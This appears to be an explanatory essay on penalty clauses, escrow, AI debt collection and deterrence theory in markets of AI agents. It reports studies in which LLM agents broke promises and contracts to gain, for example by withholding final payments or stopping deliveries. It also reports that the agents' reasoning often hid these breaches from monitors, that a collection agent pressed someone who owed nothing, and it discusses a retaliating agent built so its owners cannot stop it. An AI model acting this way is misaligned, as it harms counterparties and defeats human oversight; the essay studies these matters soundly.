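A legal limit protects the seller only if somebody brings the clause before a court. With an ordinary penalty clause, if the seller refuses to pay the 20, the buyer has to sue, and a judge decides whether the clause is valid before the seller pays anything. If suing costs 30, the buyer won't bother, so the seller can ignore the clause.

Escrow shifts the burden of suing from the buyer to the seller. The third party, or a program that controls the deposit, pays the buyer as soon as the agreed condition is met, so the deposit deters the seller even if both know that neither would go to court. But a seller that did deliver, or that agreed to an invalid clause, has to sue to get its money back. If suing also costs 30, the seller won't try to recover the 20. Penalty law still applies in principle, but it no longer protects the seller much when the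 sum is small.

Several proposals for markets of AI agents rely on automatic forfeiture. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests holding an agent's reward in escrow until somebody has verified its work. An agent that violates its constraints would lose the reward and pay a further penalty proportional to the violation's severity. Agents could also deposit computing resources, such as processor hours, as a bond. The proposal leaves the detailed design, including how to measure severity, to later work.

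*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) says that enforceable commitments could help people and small organisations delegate work to providers whose systems they cannot inspect. It suggests automatic remedies for failures that records can establish. The trigger must be decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether it has occurred. "The carrier scanned the parcel by noon on Friday" would qualify, but "the seller made reasonable efforts" would not. Before signing, the parties could list the unproven assumptions, who is responsible for each, and what will happen if one proves false.

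A decidable trigger can still produce the wrong result when something unforeseen happens. Suppose a flood closes the road and the goods will arrive two days late, which would cost the buyer only 2. A human seller would probably call the buyer and agree on a new date. If the program checks only the Friday deadline, the seller loses 20. If the penalty were 70, the seller would rather pay 50 for a helicopter, and the two sides together would waste 48. A cap on the penalty, or conditions for its release, could reduce such losses.

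LLM agents have not been good at anticipating such events. In the catering simulation by Sajja and colleagues, described above, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely included terms for contingencies unless the researchers told them to. Including them made the contracts hardly more likely to succeed. On average, two parties trying to comply would have fulfilled every term of a negotiated contract only 90 per cent of the time. If every contract had carried an automatic penalty, somebody would have paid it about one time in ten despite trying to comply.

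These agents also reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and 15.1 per cent of the contracts were not expected to benefit both sides. Unlike a bad price, which loses the principal a known amount, a bad penalty clause may cost the principal nothing for months and then a great deal.

### How often do LLM agents break promises?

The case for taking these risks depends on how agents behave without penalties. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would keep public promises in six simple games. In each game, all players announced what they would do, then each privately chose an action. Breaking a promise carried no penalty, and each game was played only once. The models acted differently from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

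In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $6 more than a cheap one and is worth $5 more to the person who eats it. A diner who has promised to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gains $3.80, because the other four pay most of the extra cost. A $4 fine for breaking the promise would make it credible.

The overall figure exaggerates how often the models would harm a partner, because many deviations were harmless. If several people have volunteered for a job that needs only one, for instance, one of them can drop out without hurting anyone. The models deviated in 72.9 per cent of cases where they could gain without harming the group. The rate was 38.4 per cent where the gain would harm the group, and this figure is more relevant to a buyer assessing a seller.

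The prompts also instructed the models to maximise their payout. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves and told each model that it had made one, so that all models faced the same choices. They expect that models would also break promises of their own, but did not test this. In most cases, the models' written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. A principal who checks that reasoning for bad faith could therefore miss many breaches, while a deposit would work without anyone having to detect intent.

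To test how the models carried out contracts separately from how they negotiated them, Sajja and colleagues had them carry out 180 prepared contracts in the catering simulation with partners that followed fixed rules. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90 per cent of its contracts with a cooperative supplier, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. It scored 366.1 on average, while a program that complied as long as its partner did averaged 343.8. As suppliers, the three models broke between 16 and 42 per cent of contracts with a cooperative customer.

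One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until it calculated that the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then it stopped. The seller in the example makes the same calculation. A large enough deposit would have made it cheaper for the supplier to keep delivering than to stop.

The models broke contracts about as often when the researchers made them easier to fulfil, raising the chance of success from 55 to 95 per cent, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis, which used an LLM to read the agents' reasoning, classified 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6 per cent of the suppliers'. A penalty can deter a deliberate breach, but for many of the suppliers' breaches it would mainly have compensated the customer and punished a mistake.

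### Do binding contracts improve the results?

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested automatic enforcement. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every move. One player had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so on many boards at least one needed the other's help. A player earned 20 points for finishing and 5 for each chip left over.

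Without a contract, players could promise chips for each other's moves and later refuse to hand them over. On average, the six models failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises when they fell due. The rate was 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. In another version, the players first negotiated a contract about specific squares, and a program transferred the chip when a player reached one of them. If the player who owed the chip had none left, its score dropped to zero.

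With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. On boards where only one player needed help, that player had more to lose from a broken promise. Its average reward rose by 68 per cent with a contract, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

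The experiment is better evidence about automatic transfers than about penalties. A player with enough chips could not break its contract, because the program moved the chip automatically. The penalty mattered only to a player that had promised more than it could supply. That player would lose all its points, which could be as many as 70, for failing to supply a chip worth 5. An English court would readily find that penalty out of all proportion.

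Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on the boards where each player needed the other, with both players finishing in only 46 per cent of games. An LLM judge decided before each move whether the contract covered it. These contracts promised about as many squares as the programmed ones, but usually not enough to reach the goal, and the players then made fewer additional trades. When they refused a further trade, they cited their contract as the reason in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent under the programmed contracts. The models were fairly small or old by 2026 standards, and all but one played each board only once per type of contract, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current agents.

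A commitment that binds only one side can make things worse. In *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models read stories about dangerous conflicts and chose how to act. When six models were also told that the other party had signed a legal contract to cooperate, with heavy penalties for breaking it, the share of outcomes with the best total result rose by only 3 percentage points, from 62 per cent.

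Some of the stories followed the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. The contract message increased crashes from 6 to 38 per cent. Both sides received the same message, so each expected the other to swerve, and nothing in the game enforced the contract. A working contract would have made one of them swerve or pay the penalty. But the models' choices still show that an agent may take advantage of a partner who has committed itself first.

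Cobben and colleagues also tried a version in which both parties would pay a penalty for deviating. This improved the results too, although the models only read about the penalties and never had to pay them. Some customers in the catering simulation withheld their last payment, which also suggests that both parties should be bound. If the seller has to leave a deposit, the buyer's money should be in escrow as well.

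### Which clauses would an incapacity rule out?

Enforcing a penalty clause often doesn't hurt the party that enforces it. When the seller breaks the contract, the buyer collects 20 and is better off. The seller has committed itself to pay, but this is a promise to the buyer rather than a threat against it. Taken literally, a blanket incapacity to make binding threats would therefore still let an agent agree to the deposit of 20, whichever side it represented.

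An agent with a blanket incapacity could not commit in advance to clauses that make the injured party hurt itself as well. Some of the catering contracts contained a "grim trigger", which ends all dealings after a single violation. Suppose that a delivery arrives late, but the buyer would still gain 10 from each remaining order. Ending the contract would forfeit those gains. A deposit could often deter the seller just as well without making the buyer give up the remaining orders.

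A cautious developer might go further and stop agents from agreeing to any term that punishes a breach. In the example, the buyer would then lose a gain of 10 and the seller a gain of 15, unless they found another way to make the sale safe. They could split the payment into 10 in advance and 20 on delivery, but the buyer could then gain 20 by taking the goods and not paying, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. They could instead put the whole price in escrow until the goods arrive, which protects both sides as long as the seller does not need the money earlier to buy materials.

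A ban on AI agents agreeing to penalty clauses would be hardest on principals who aren't yet known. An established manufacturer can often get payment in advance because of its reputation. A new supplier that sells through an AI agent has no reputation yet, and a deposit may be the only assurance it can give.

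## When may an agent threaten to enforce a right?

A supplier that has delivered goods on credit has a right to its money, but it may have to sue to get it. Suppose a customer owes 500 on an invoice, and taking the case to court would cost the supplier 800 in fees, legal advice and staff time that it cannot recover. Suing would leave the supplier 300 worse off than writing off the debt. A customer who knows this can ignore the supplier's demands for payment. Tenants whose landlords withhold their deposits have the same problem, and so do photographers whose pictures appear on websites without a licence.

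A lawsuit over such a claim is a costly response even though the supplier is in the right, so a threat to sue is either a bluff or a binding threat. If the loser had to pay the winner's costs, a supplier with a strong case could expect to get most of the 800 back. But in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, and in England the winner of a small claim can recover very little of its costs.

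### Committing to sue anyway

The supplier could deposit 400 with a third party on the condition that it forfeits the money if it ever drops a claim for an unpaid invoice. Dropping the claim would then cost it 400 and suing only 300, so it would sue. A customer who believed this would pay, because a lawsuit would cost the customer the same 500 plus the expense of defending itself.

The commitment costs nothing if every customer pays on receiving the threat. The supplier loses 300 each time a customer refuses and it has to sue. If a share *p* of customers pay at once, the supplier makes 500*p* − 300(1 − *p*) per invoice on average, which is positive when *p* is above 37.5 per cent. It loses more on customers who have no money, because it spends 800 and collects nothing. It could exempt them from the commitment, but other customers would then have a reason to claim they have no money.

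Large creditors can rely on reputation instead, and so could a company whose AI agents represented thousands of tenants. Each tenant would gain from the lawsuits the company had brought for others. But a tenant whose landlord still refused to pay would have to lose 300 for the sake of future customers, unless the company covered the loss.

### Making claims cheap

An AI agent could also collect the invoice, the delivery note and the emails, fill in the court forms and prepare the evidence. If this cut the cost of suing from 800 to 50, the supplier would gain 450 by going to court. Its threat to sue would then be credible without any commitment, so even an agent that could not make any binding threats could still make it.

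| Cost of pursuing a claim of 500 | Gain from suing if the claim is certain to succeed | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | −300 | none is high enough |
| 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 50 | 450 | 10% |

The cost may be higher than 50. Software can't remove court fees or the expense of finding a debtor's assets after a judgment, and the customer could use its own agent to dispute every line of the invoice. Some claimants could share the cost instead. If one website had used pictures by 20 photographers, a joint case costing 2,000 would bring in 10,000, again without any commitment.

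A drawback of cheap claims is that weak ones become worth bringing, as the last column of the table shows. When suing costs 50, a claim for 500 is worth bringing if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of success. Suppose an agency buys 1,000 old debts of 500 each, and 50 of the debtors have already paid. The agency would sue nobody at 800 per case, but at 50 it can sue all of them, including the 50 who owe nothing. If advice and lost time cost each of those 50 people 200, they lose 10,000 in total, and the agency bears none of it. Some might pay up to 200 to be left alone. Others might ignore the papers, in which case a court will usually rule against them by default.

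One remedy would be to make claimants pay 200 to anyone they pursue wrongly. This would raise the break-even chance of winning from 10 to about 36 per cent, so an agency would have more reason to check its records first.

Futurism's *Debt Collectors Are Being Replaced With AI Agents* relays a WIRED report of one mistaken claim. An AI voice agent working for the company ProCollect called a man in Seattle about a $266 dispute with a former landlord. He had already settled it, but the agent asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer, and at first refused to connect him to a person. The employee he eventually reached confirmed that he owed nothing. Another company, Altur, uses AI agents to place more than 2.5 million debt calls a month, so even a small error rate would affect many people.

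### Which threats does the law allow?

The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (GovInfo) forbids debt collectors to threaten any action that they cannot legally take or do not intend to take. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) repeats the ban in *§ 1006.18 False, deceptive, or misleading representations or means*. For example, a collector may warn of seizing a debtor's property or garnishing their wages only if the action would be lawful and the collector or creditor intends to take it. The Act mainly covers firms that collect consumer debts for others, so it would not normally apply to a supplier pursuing another business over an invoice.

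The ban on threats that nobody intends to carry out does not cover binding threats. A collector that does not intend to spend 800 to recover 500 may not threaten to sue, but one that has bound itself to sue at a loss may, because it does intend to sue. The rule therefore gives creditors an extra reason to commit themselves to suing, or to make lawsuits cheap enough to be worth bringing.

A collector's AI agent may therefore threaten only what its principal intends to do. An agent given only the amount owed cannot determine what that is. Suppose a principal never sues over debts under 1,000. If its language model improvises a warning that a smaller debt will go to court on Friday, the principal may have broken the law without knowing about the threat. It would be safer for the principal to record the steps it has decided to take on each account, update that record whenever its plans change,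 and let the agent mention only those steps.

Researchers are already training agents to follow such rules. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a fairly small language model to make collection calls in Thai. The agent must confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt, then identify itself and the creditor and state the amount. They trained it on 2,506 conversations from 297 randomised procedures and tested it on four procedures it had not seen. They also audited the specification behind the system and found 11 defects, so an agent may also go wrong by following badly written rules.

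An agent must also understand the debtor's answers. In National Law Review's *AI in Debt Collection*, John McNamara, a former official who helped write the bureau's rules and now works for a company that sells collection software, warns that an AI system may miss the legal significance of a consumer's words. For example, "I paid that in March" may legally count as disputing the debt. A collector that reports the debt to others must then say that the debtor disputes it.

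The law of duress limits threats in a different way, by letting people cancel agreements they made under improper pressure. In American law, according to Varsity Tutors' *BAR EXAM (UNIFORM) • CONTRACTS*, the threat must have been improper and left the victim with no reasonable alternative. Section 176 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lists the improper kinds, which include threats of crimes and of criminal prosecution. A threat to bring a civil lawsuit is on the list only if the person making it acts in bad faith, for instance to extract a wholly unrelated concession.

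Under Section 176, a threat that leads to an agreement on unfair terms is also improper if the threatened act would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person who makes the threat. This test is close to the definition of a binding threat, and a lawsuit that costs 800 to recover 500 would meet this test. But a customer who pays the 500 it owes has not agreed to unfair terms, so the supplier's threat would probably be allowed. If the supplier used the same threat to get 700, the customer would have a much better case for recovering the extra 200.

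Legal scholars disagree about what makes a threat of lawful action wrongful. In *Duress as Rent-Seeking*, Seidenfeld and Mungan argue that courts have no coherent answer, and propose condemning threats motivated by rent-seeking, which roughly means trying to take wealth from others without creating any. Elhauge proposes asking whether a threat is contrived, meaning that the threatened action would not happen if nobody could make threats. The supplier's threat to sue would be contrived if the lawsuit cost 800, but not if it cost 50, because the supplier would then gain by suing even if it could not warn the customer first.

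English courts rarely cancel commercial agreements because of a threat to do something lawful. The leading case is *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2021. Times Travel was a travel agent that made almost all its money selling flights to Pakistan, and only this airline operated them. According to UKSC Blog, some agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. The airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their contract, both of which it was entitled to do. To stay in business, Times Travel signed a new contract that gave up its claim to past commission.

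Times Travel later sued for the commission and lost. Lord Hodge explained that English courts had recognised duress by lawful threats in two situations. In one, someone exploits knowledge of a crime by the victim or someone close to them. In the other, someone facing a claim from the victim uses reprehensible means to make the victim vulnerable and force them to drop the claim. The court did not consider the airline's conduct reprehensible, and noted that the airline genuinely believed it did not owe the money.

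Lord Burrows agreed with the result but would have asked whether the demand was justified. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes a similar idea from Lord Atkin's older judgment on blackmail, that a person has to justify "not the threat, but the demand". This test suits the enforcement of rights, because a demand for an unpaid invoice is justified whatever the lawsuit would cost. The test is harder to apply when the parties dispute the debt.

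In *Times Travel*, an airline's lawful threat stopped somebody from enforcing a claim. The airline may not have needed to commit itself to carrying out the threat, since passengers flying to Pakistan could presumably have bought its tickets from another seller. If so, an AI agent that was unable to commit to any threat could still have made this one.

### Do people pay when an AI asks?

A lawful demand for payment may have little effect. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI callers at a large Chinese consumer lender. Both told late borrowers what they owed, warned them of the consequences of not paying, and tried to get them to promise to pay.

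The researchers used two designs. The first was a regression discontinuity with about a million debts, based on a company rule. AI callers kept nearly all debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers just above and just below 300 yuan were otherwise similar, so a jump in repayment at that point can be attributed to the difference in callers.

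The other design was a randomised experiment with 147,424 larger debts, all owed by people who were late for the second time. AI callers handled a random half of the debts from day 2 to day 5, and human callers took over on day 6. Human callers handled the other half from the start.

The table shows how much less the company had collected when it used AI callers, in percentage points of the amount overdue. Later payments count for slightly less than early ones.

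| Days after the due date | Small debts: AI callers throughout | Larger debts: AI callers until day 5, then people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 360 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

For small debts, the gap was widest after about a month. It then narrowed, perhaps because the AI callers kept calling almost twice a day while human callers made less effort. The early figures for these debts understate the difference because AI callers also handled some debts just above 300 yuan in the first few days.

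In the randomised experiment, human callers made up most of the shortfall soon after they took over, but a small part remained after a year. Borrowers whom an AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Of these borrowers, 62.7 per cent were late with the next monthly payment, compared with 60.4 per cent of the others, and there was still a difference after twelve months. By contrast, when the first human caller was inexperienced or called at a weekend, the company soon recovered what it lost. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI calls do some damage that human calls don't, but they can't rule out that an equally ineffective person would have done the same.

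Promises may explain part of the gap. In the first call they answered, 65.0 per cent of borrowers called by a person promised to pay, compared with 44.2 per cent of those called by an AI. Among those who promised a person, 53.9 per cent paid at least something the same day, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who promised an AI, even though human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the following day and the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. The difference was much smaller among borrowers who made no promise, of whom 27.9 per cent paid the same day after speaking to a person and 21.7 per cent after speaking to an AI. However, borrowers chose whether to promise, so these figures do not show how much promising changed their behaviour.

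Human callers also rang more often, but Choi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for only 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on day 2. Human callers were more likely to call a borrower's relatives and colleagues, which may explain some of the gap. From April 2022, the company barred all callers from doing this before day 5. The gap through day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 after, so most of it remained.

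The AI in this experiment is old. The company introduced AI callers in 2018, and the six versions studied date from 2021 and 2022. They spoke in a recognisably artificial voice, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script. Their calls lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for human callers. The best upgrade raised collections over the first five days by 3 points, but did not noticeably reduce the long-term damage. A current voice agent could hold a much better conversation, though borrowers might still feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine.

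The experiment shows that this AI's demands were less effective than a person's, even though both were calling for the same lender. It can't show whether the AI's threats were also less effective, because the researchers did not vary which consequences the callers mentioned or whether the lender carried them out. Borrowers may have doubted the AI's warnings, felt less ashamed, or had nobody to discuss their problem with. To separate these explanations, a lender would have to randomly assign both the warnings and the callers.

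Some of the scripted warnings would also be risky under the American rule. The AI could tell borrowers that their bill would go immediately to a specialised collection agency if they missed the agreed deadline. But the company rarely used outside agencies before day 26, and the script was the same every day.

### What later studies add

Newer research does not settle how well current AI callers collect debts. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports that an agency collected more from Dutch borrowers, with fewer calls, when an algorithm rather than its staff chose whom to call. But people made all the calls (AEA RCT Registry, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*), so the result shows the effect of letting an algorithm choose the borrowers, not how borrowers respond to a demand from an AI.

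For *AI in Debt Collection* (2026), Goetze, Clajus and Stricker asked 3,514 people in eleven European countries to judge a conversation with either a human or an AI collector. Participants considered the human fairer and the AI more efficient. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* (2026), the estimated chance of feeling judged was 19 per cent with the human and 11 per cent with the AI, while trust in the information was almost the same, at 85 and 84 per cent. If shame makes some people pay, feeling less judged could lower repayment. The study can't test this, because participants only read a script in which a borrower asked for instalments and got them.

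Language models have trouble even with simulated debtors. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces DebtBench, a test in which models negotiate with debtors of different personalities. Most existing models succeeded less than 75 per cent of the time. Voice agents have done better in hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that job applicants interviewed by an AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer. But applicants want the interview to succeed, unlike many debtors, who don't want to be called at all.

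### When punishment helps and when it backfires

Many people will enforce a rule at their own expense even when nothing commits them to doing so. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens per round. Each token paid into a common project earned 0.4 for every member, so the group received 1.6 in total, but the contributor lost 0.6 overall. Without punishment, contributions fell over ten rounds until most people gave little or nothing.

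In other rounds, members could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing who had contributed. Contributions rose sharply, and groups that stayed together eventually contributed nearly everything. Contributions also rose when the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round, even though members who punished others could not expect to benefit from the increase.

Some suppliers would likewise spend 800 to recover 500 because they can't bear to let the customer get away with it. A customer who fears this may pay, even though the supplier has made no commitment. An AI agent that considers only money would drop the case, and a customer who knew this would have less to fear. The agent could still sue if its principal preferred losing 300 to letting the matter go. This would not be a costly response, because the principal would get what it wanted. But a developer would find it hard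 to tell such a principal from one that only claimed to be angry.

Announcing a punishment in advance can also reduce cooperation. In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003), Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach gave investors 10 units each, which they could send to another person. The researchers tripled whatever an investor sent, and the recipient decided how much to return. Investors stated how much they wanted back, and some could also commit to fining the recipient 4 units for returning less.

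Recipients who faced the fine returned about 30 per cent of the tripled sum. They returned about 40 per cent where no fine was possible, and nearly half where the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. The fine did the most harm when the investor demanded a large share for himself, and little when the demand was modest. A fine of 4 was also too small to force a selfish person to return much more than 4, so it gave recipients a reason for resentment but little reason to comply.

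Recipients in this experiment owed no fixed sum, and a borrower who accepts that a debt is due may resent a warning less. But a threat to collect a wrong or inflated bill resembles the greedy demands that backfired. Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers with good credit may mainly need a reminder, which an AI caller can provide. An agent could start with a reminder and mention a lawsuit only to people who ignore it, and only if its principal intends to sue.

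## When is a commitment to retaliate a defence?

Unlike a supplier chasing an unpaid invoice, a company that uses deterrence is trying to prevent a loss, not recover one. Suppose a criminal group could break into a company's computers and copy its designs. The group would gain 30 and the company would lose 40. The company could retaliate by wrecking the group's servers, which would cost the group 50 and the company 10 in staff and equipment.

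| Outcome | Company gets | Group gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | −40 | 30 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −50 | −20 |

After an attack, retaliating would only lower the company's payoff from −40 to −50. The group can work this out, so it attacks and expects to keep its gain of 30. But if the company has bound itself to retaliate, and the group knows this, an attack would leave the group with −20, so it does better to stay away. The company then avoids both the loss of 40 from an attack and the further loss of 10 from retaliating.

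Substitutes for a binding threat are harder to find when dealing with a criminal group than in a commercial dispute. The group won't leave a deposit or sign a penalty clause, and often no court can reach it.

The company could use the same equipment to demand 15 a year from a harmless neighbour. Its commitment is defensive because the company would retaliate only in response to a wrong and asks only to be left alone.

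### What false alarms cost

Suppose the commitment prevents *a* attacks in an average year, and *f* times a year the company strikes at someone who has not attacked it. The company saves 40*a* and spends 10*f*, so it gains overall as long as *f* is below 4*a*. It would still gain with three false alarms for every attack prevented.

Each party that the company hits by mistake loses 50. If that loss counts as much as the company's own, each false alarm causes a total loss of 60, and the commitment does more good than harm only if *f* is below two thirds of *a*. A company that prevented six attacks a year and made ten mistakes would be 140 better off, while its innocent victims would lose 500 in total.

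This calculation leaves out the 30 that the group forgoes by staying away, on the assumption that nobody is entitled to the profits of a break-in. It also leaves out attacks that happen despite the commitment. Retaliating against each of those costs the company another 10, so the company's own condition is that false alarms and undeterred attacks together stay below 4*a*.

When *f* is between two thirds of *a* and 4*a*, the commitment is good for the company but bad overall. An AI agent that considers only its principal's interests would still make the commitment. If the company had to compensate everyone it retaliated against by mistake, the commitment would be good for the company only when *f* was below two thirds of *a*.

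Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because a group that may be hit whether or not it attacks has less reason to hold back. Let *p* be the chance that the company retaliates if the group attacks, and *r* the chance that it hits the group without cause. The group gets 30 − 50*p* on average if it attacks and −50*r* if it stays away, so it will stay away only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than 0.6. If the company retaliates against 90 per cent of attackers but also hits 35 per cent of innocent groups, a group loses 15 on average by attacking and 17.5 by staying away, so it does better to attack.

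Some moral arguments for deterrence do not justify retaliating against the wrong party by mistake. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, bases the right to self-defence on a principle about people whose wrongful conduct forces others to choose between harming them and being harmed, and argues that the same grounds justify at least some deterrent violence. Someone who has attacked nobody has not forced this choice on the company, so the argument does not give the company a right to retaliate against them.

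### Can a rational person intend to retaliate?

The company might hope to simply decide to retaliate, without using a lock or a deposit. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is possible, mostly in discussions of nuclear weapons.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considered a nuclear-armed nation that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation has to intend to carry out the threat. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

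Kavka argued that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even when retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts a principle many moral philosophers have taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, because it has few other effects. A deterrent intention also changes what the other side does, and if it works, the occasion to retaliate never arises. Kavka assumed that when a catastrophe is at stake, these effects can outweigh a small risk of doing something terrible.

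But a rational and morally good leader could not form this intention. Someone who knows they will have conclusive reasons not to do something can say they will do it, but cannot sincerely plan to. A vengeful leader could, and the experiments on costly punishment suggest that many people are vengeful enough to do so when the stakes are small. Kavka concluded that it might be right for a good leader to try to become worse, for example through a programme of re-education, and wrong for a vengeful leader to reform.

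In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka showed that the difficulty does not depend on morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect brain scanner will read your intention, and the money will arrive hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money. But because you know this, you know that you will have no reason to drink the toxin, so you can't intend to drink it.

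Kavka argues that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe. You could get round this problem by signing a legal agreement that gives all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. The billionaire's contract rules out such arrangements, but the company is free to make one. If it would forfeit more than 10 by failing to retaliate, it would have a reason to retaliate and could therefore intend to.

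Real attackers can misjudge whether a threat is sincere. Wapner (2024), who adds detection errors to the toxin puzzle, puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70 to 80 per cent. Suppose the criminal group can tell a sincere threat from a bluff 75 per cent of the time and attacks only when it believes the company is bluffing. If the company is sincere, the group attacks a quarter of the time and each attack loses the company 50, for an average loss of 12.5. If the company is bluffing, the group attacks three quarters of the time and each attack loses the company 40, for an average loss of 30. Bluffing is better only when the group's accuracy is below about 56 per cent.

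Some philosophers reject Kavka's view of intentions. Anthony Kenny had argued in 1965 that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan calls this probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it, although he believes there are other strong moral arguments against the policy.

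The philosopher David Lewis took Kavka's side in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). Forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Lewis saw no need for a single verdict on the person who does both. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived, or whether a counterattack could destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired. Retaliation might therefore serve a purpose, and Lewis thought the prospect of such a counterattack was frightening enough to deter anyone.

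The company may be in a similar position. Wrecking the group's servers is worth the cost of 10 if it has more than a one-in-four chance of preventing another loss of 40. In that case, the company needs no commitment to make its threat credible.

### Can carrying out a failed threat be rational?

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by arguing that retaliation itself can be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out the argument in steps. Someone who always chooses the act with the best consequences cannot deter an attacker, because everybody knows that this person will not retaliate. Someone with a settled disposition to retaliate can deter one and so does better on the whole, which makes it rational to acquire the disposition. Gauthier added that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational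 to have, so it is also rational to retaliate.

Mark Vorobej objects that it is best to be disposed to retaliate before an attack, but not after one. A person who follows Gauthier's advice and adopts the best disposition would therefore switch after an attack, and an attacker who foresees this would not be deterred. Gauthier could reply that the best disposition is one that rules out switching. MacIntosh answers that this reply has the same flaw, because after an attack it would be best to be someone who can switch. He proposes instead that a rational defender's preferences should change so that it prefers to retaliate.

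Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's reasoning made sense only if an earlier commitment ensured that the defender would carry out the threat. That would make the argument much less ambitious, since nobody doubts that such a commitment can deter.

Gauthier later gave up part of his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which compares threats with promises. Suppose a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would gain by breaking his promise. But even if he keeps it, he is better off than if he had never made it, because without it he would have harvested alone. If the company's threat fails and it retaliates, however, it ends up with −50, while it would have had −40 if it had never made the threat. Gauthier concluded that carrying out a single threat of this kind is not rational, and so a rational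 person cannot sincerely make one.

Gauthier argues that a policy of making threats can be rational even if the agent sometimes has to carry them out at a loss. Suppose a company would suffer ten attacks a year without such a policy, losing 400, and only one with it. If that attack costs the company 40 and retaliating costs another 10, it loses 50 in total, much less than it would have lost without the policy. If retaliating cost 1,000 instead, the company would lose 1,040, more than all ten attacks would have cost. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring disaster on the person who made it, and argues that no rational agent could sincerely make one.

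On this account, a policy of retaliation is easier to justify as rational for a company that faces many small attacks than for a state that threatens a war it would not survive. But this doesn't show that the policy is legitimate. One of Gauthier's examples is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. The firm is protecting what it already has, but a competitor that charges less has wronged nobody, and customers will pay more if the threat works. A developer who wanted agents to make only defensive threats would have to decide what each side is entitled to keep, and in most disputes both sides see themselves as the defender.

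### Does building an agent that retaliates solve the problem?

Kavka noted that a defender can hand over the retaliation to someone known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. An AI agent could be such a machine. The company would only have to build the agent, which it has a good reason to do. Nobody there would have to intend to retaliate later, when it would be pointless. MacIntosh points out that building a machine can be rational whatever one thinks of its later behaviour. Lewis likewise counted automatic retaliation among the cases in which the paradox does not arise.

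The solution works only if the company can't stop the agent. If the company keeps an off switch, it would rather use the switch after an attack than spend 10, and the attacker knows this. To deter anyone, the company would have to intend not to use the switch, which brings back the original puzzle.

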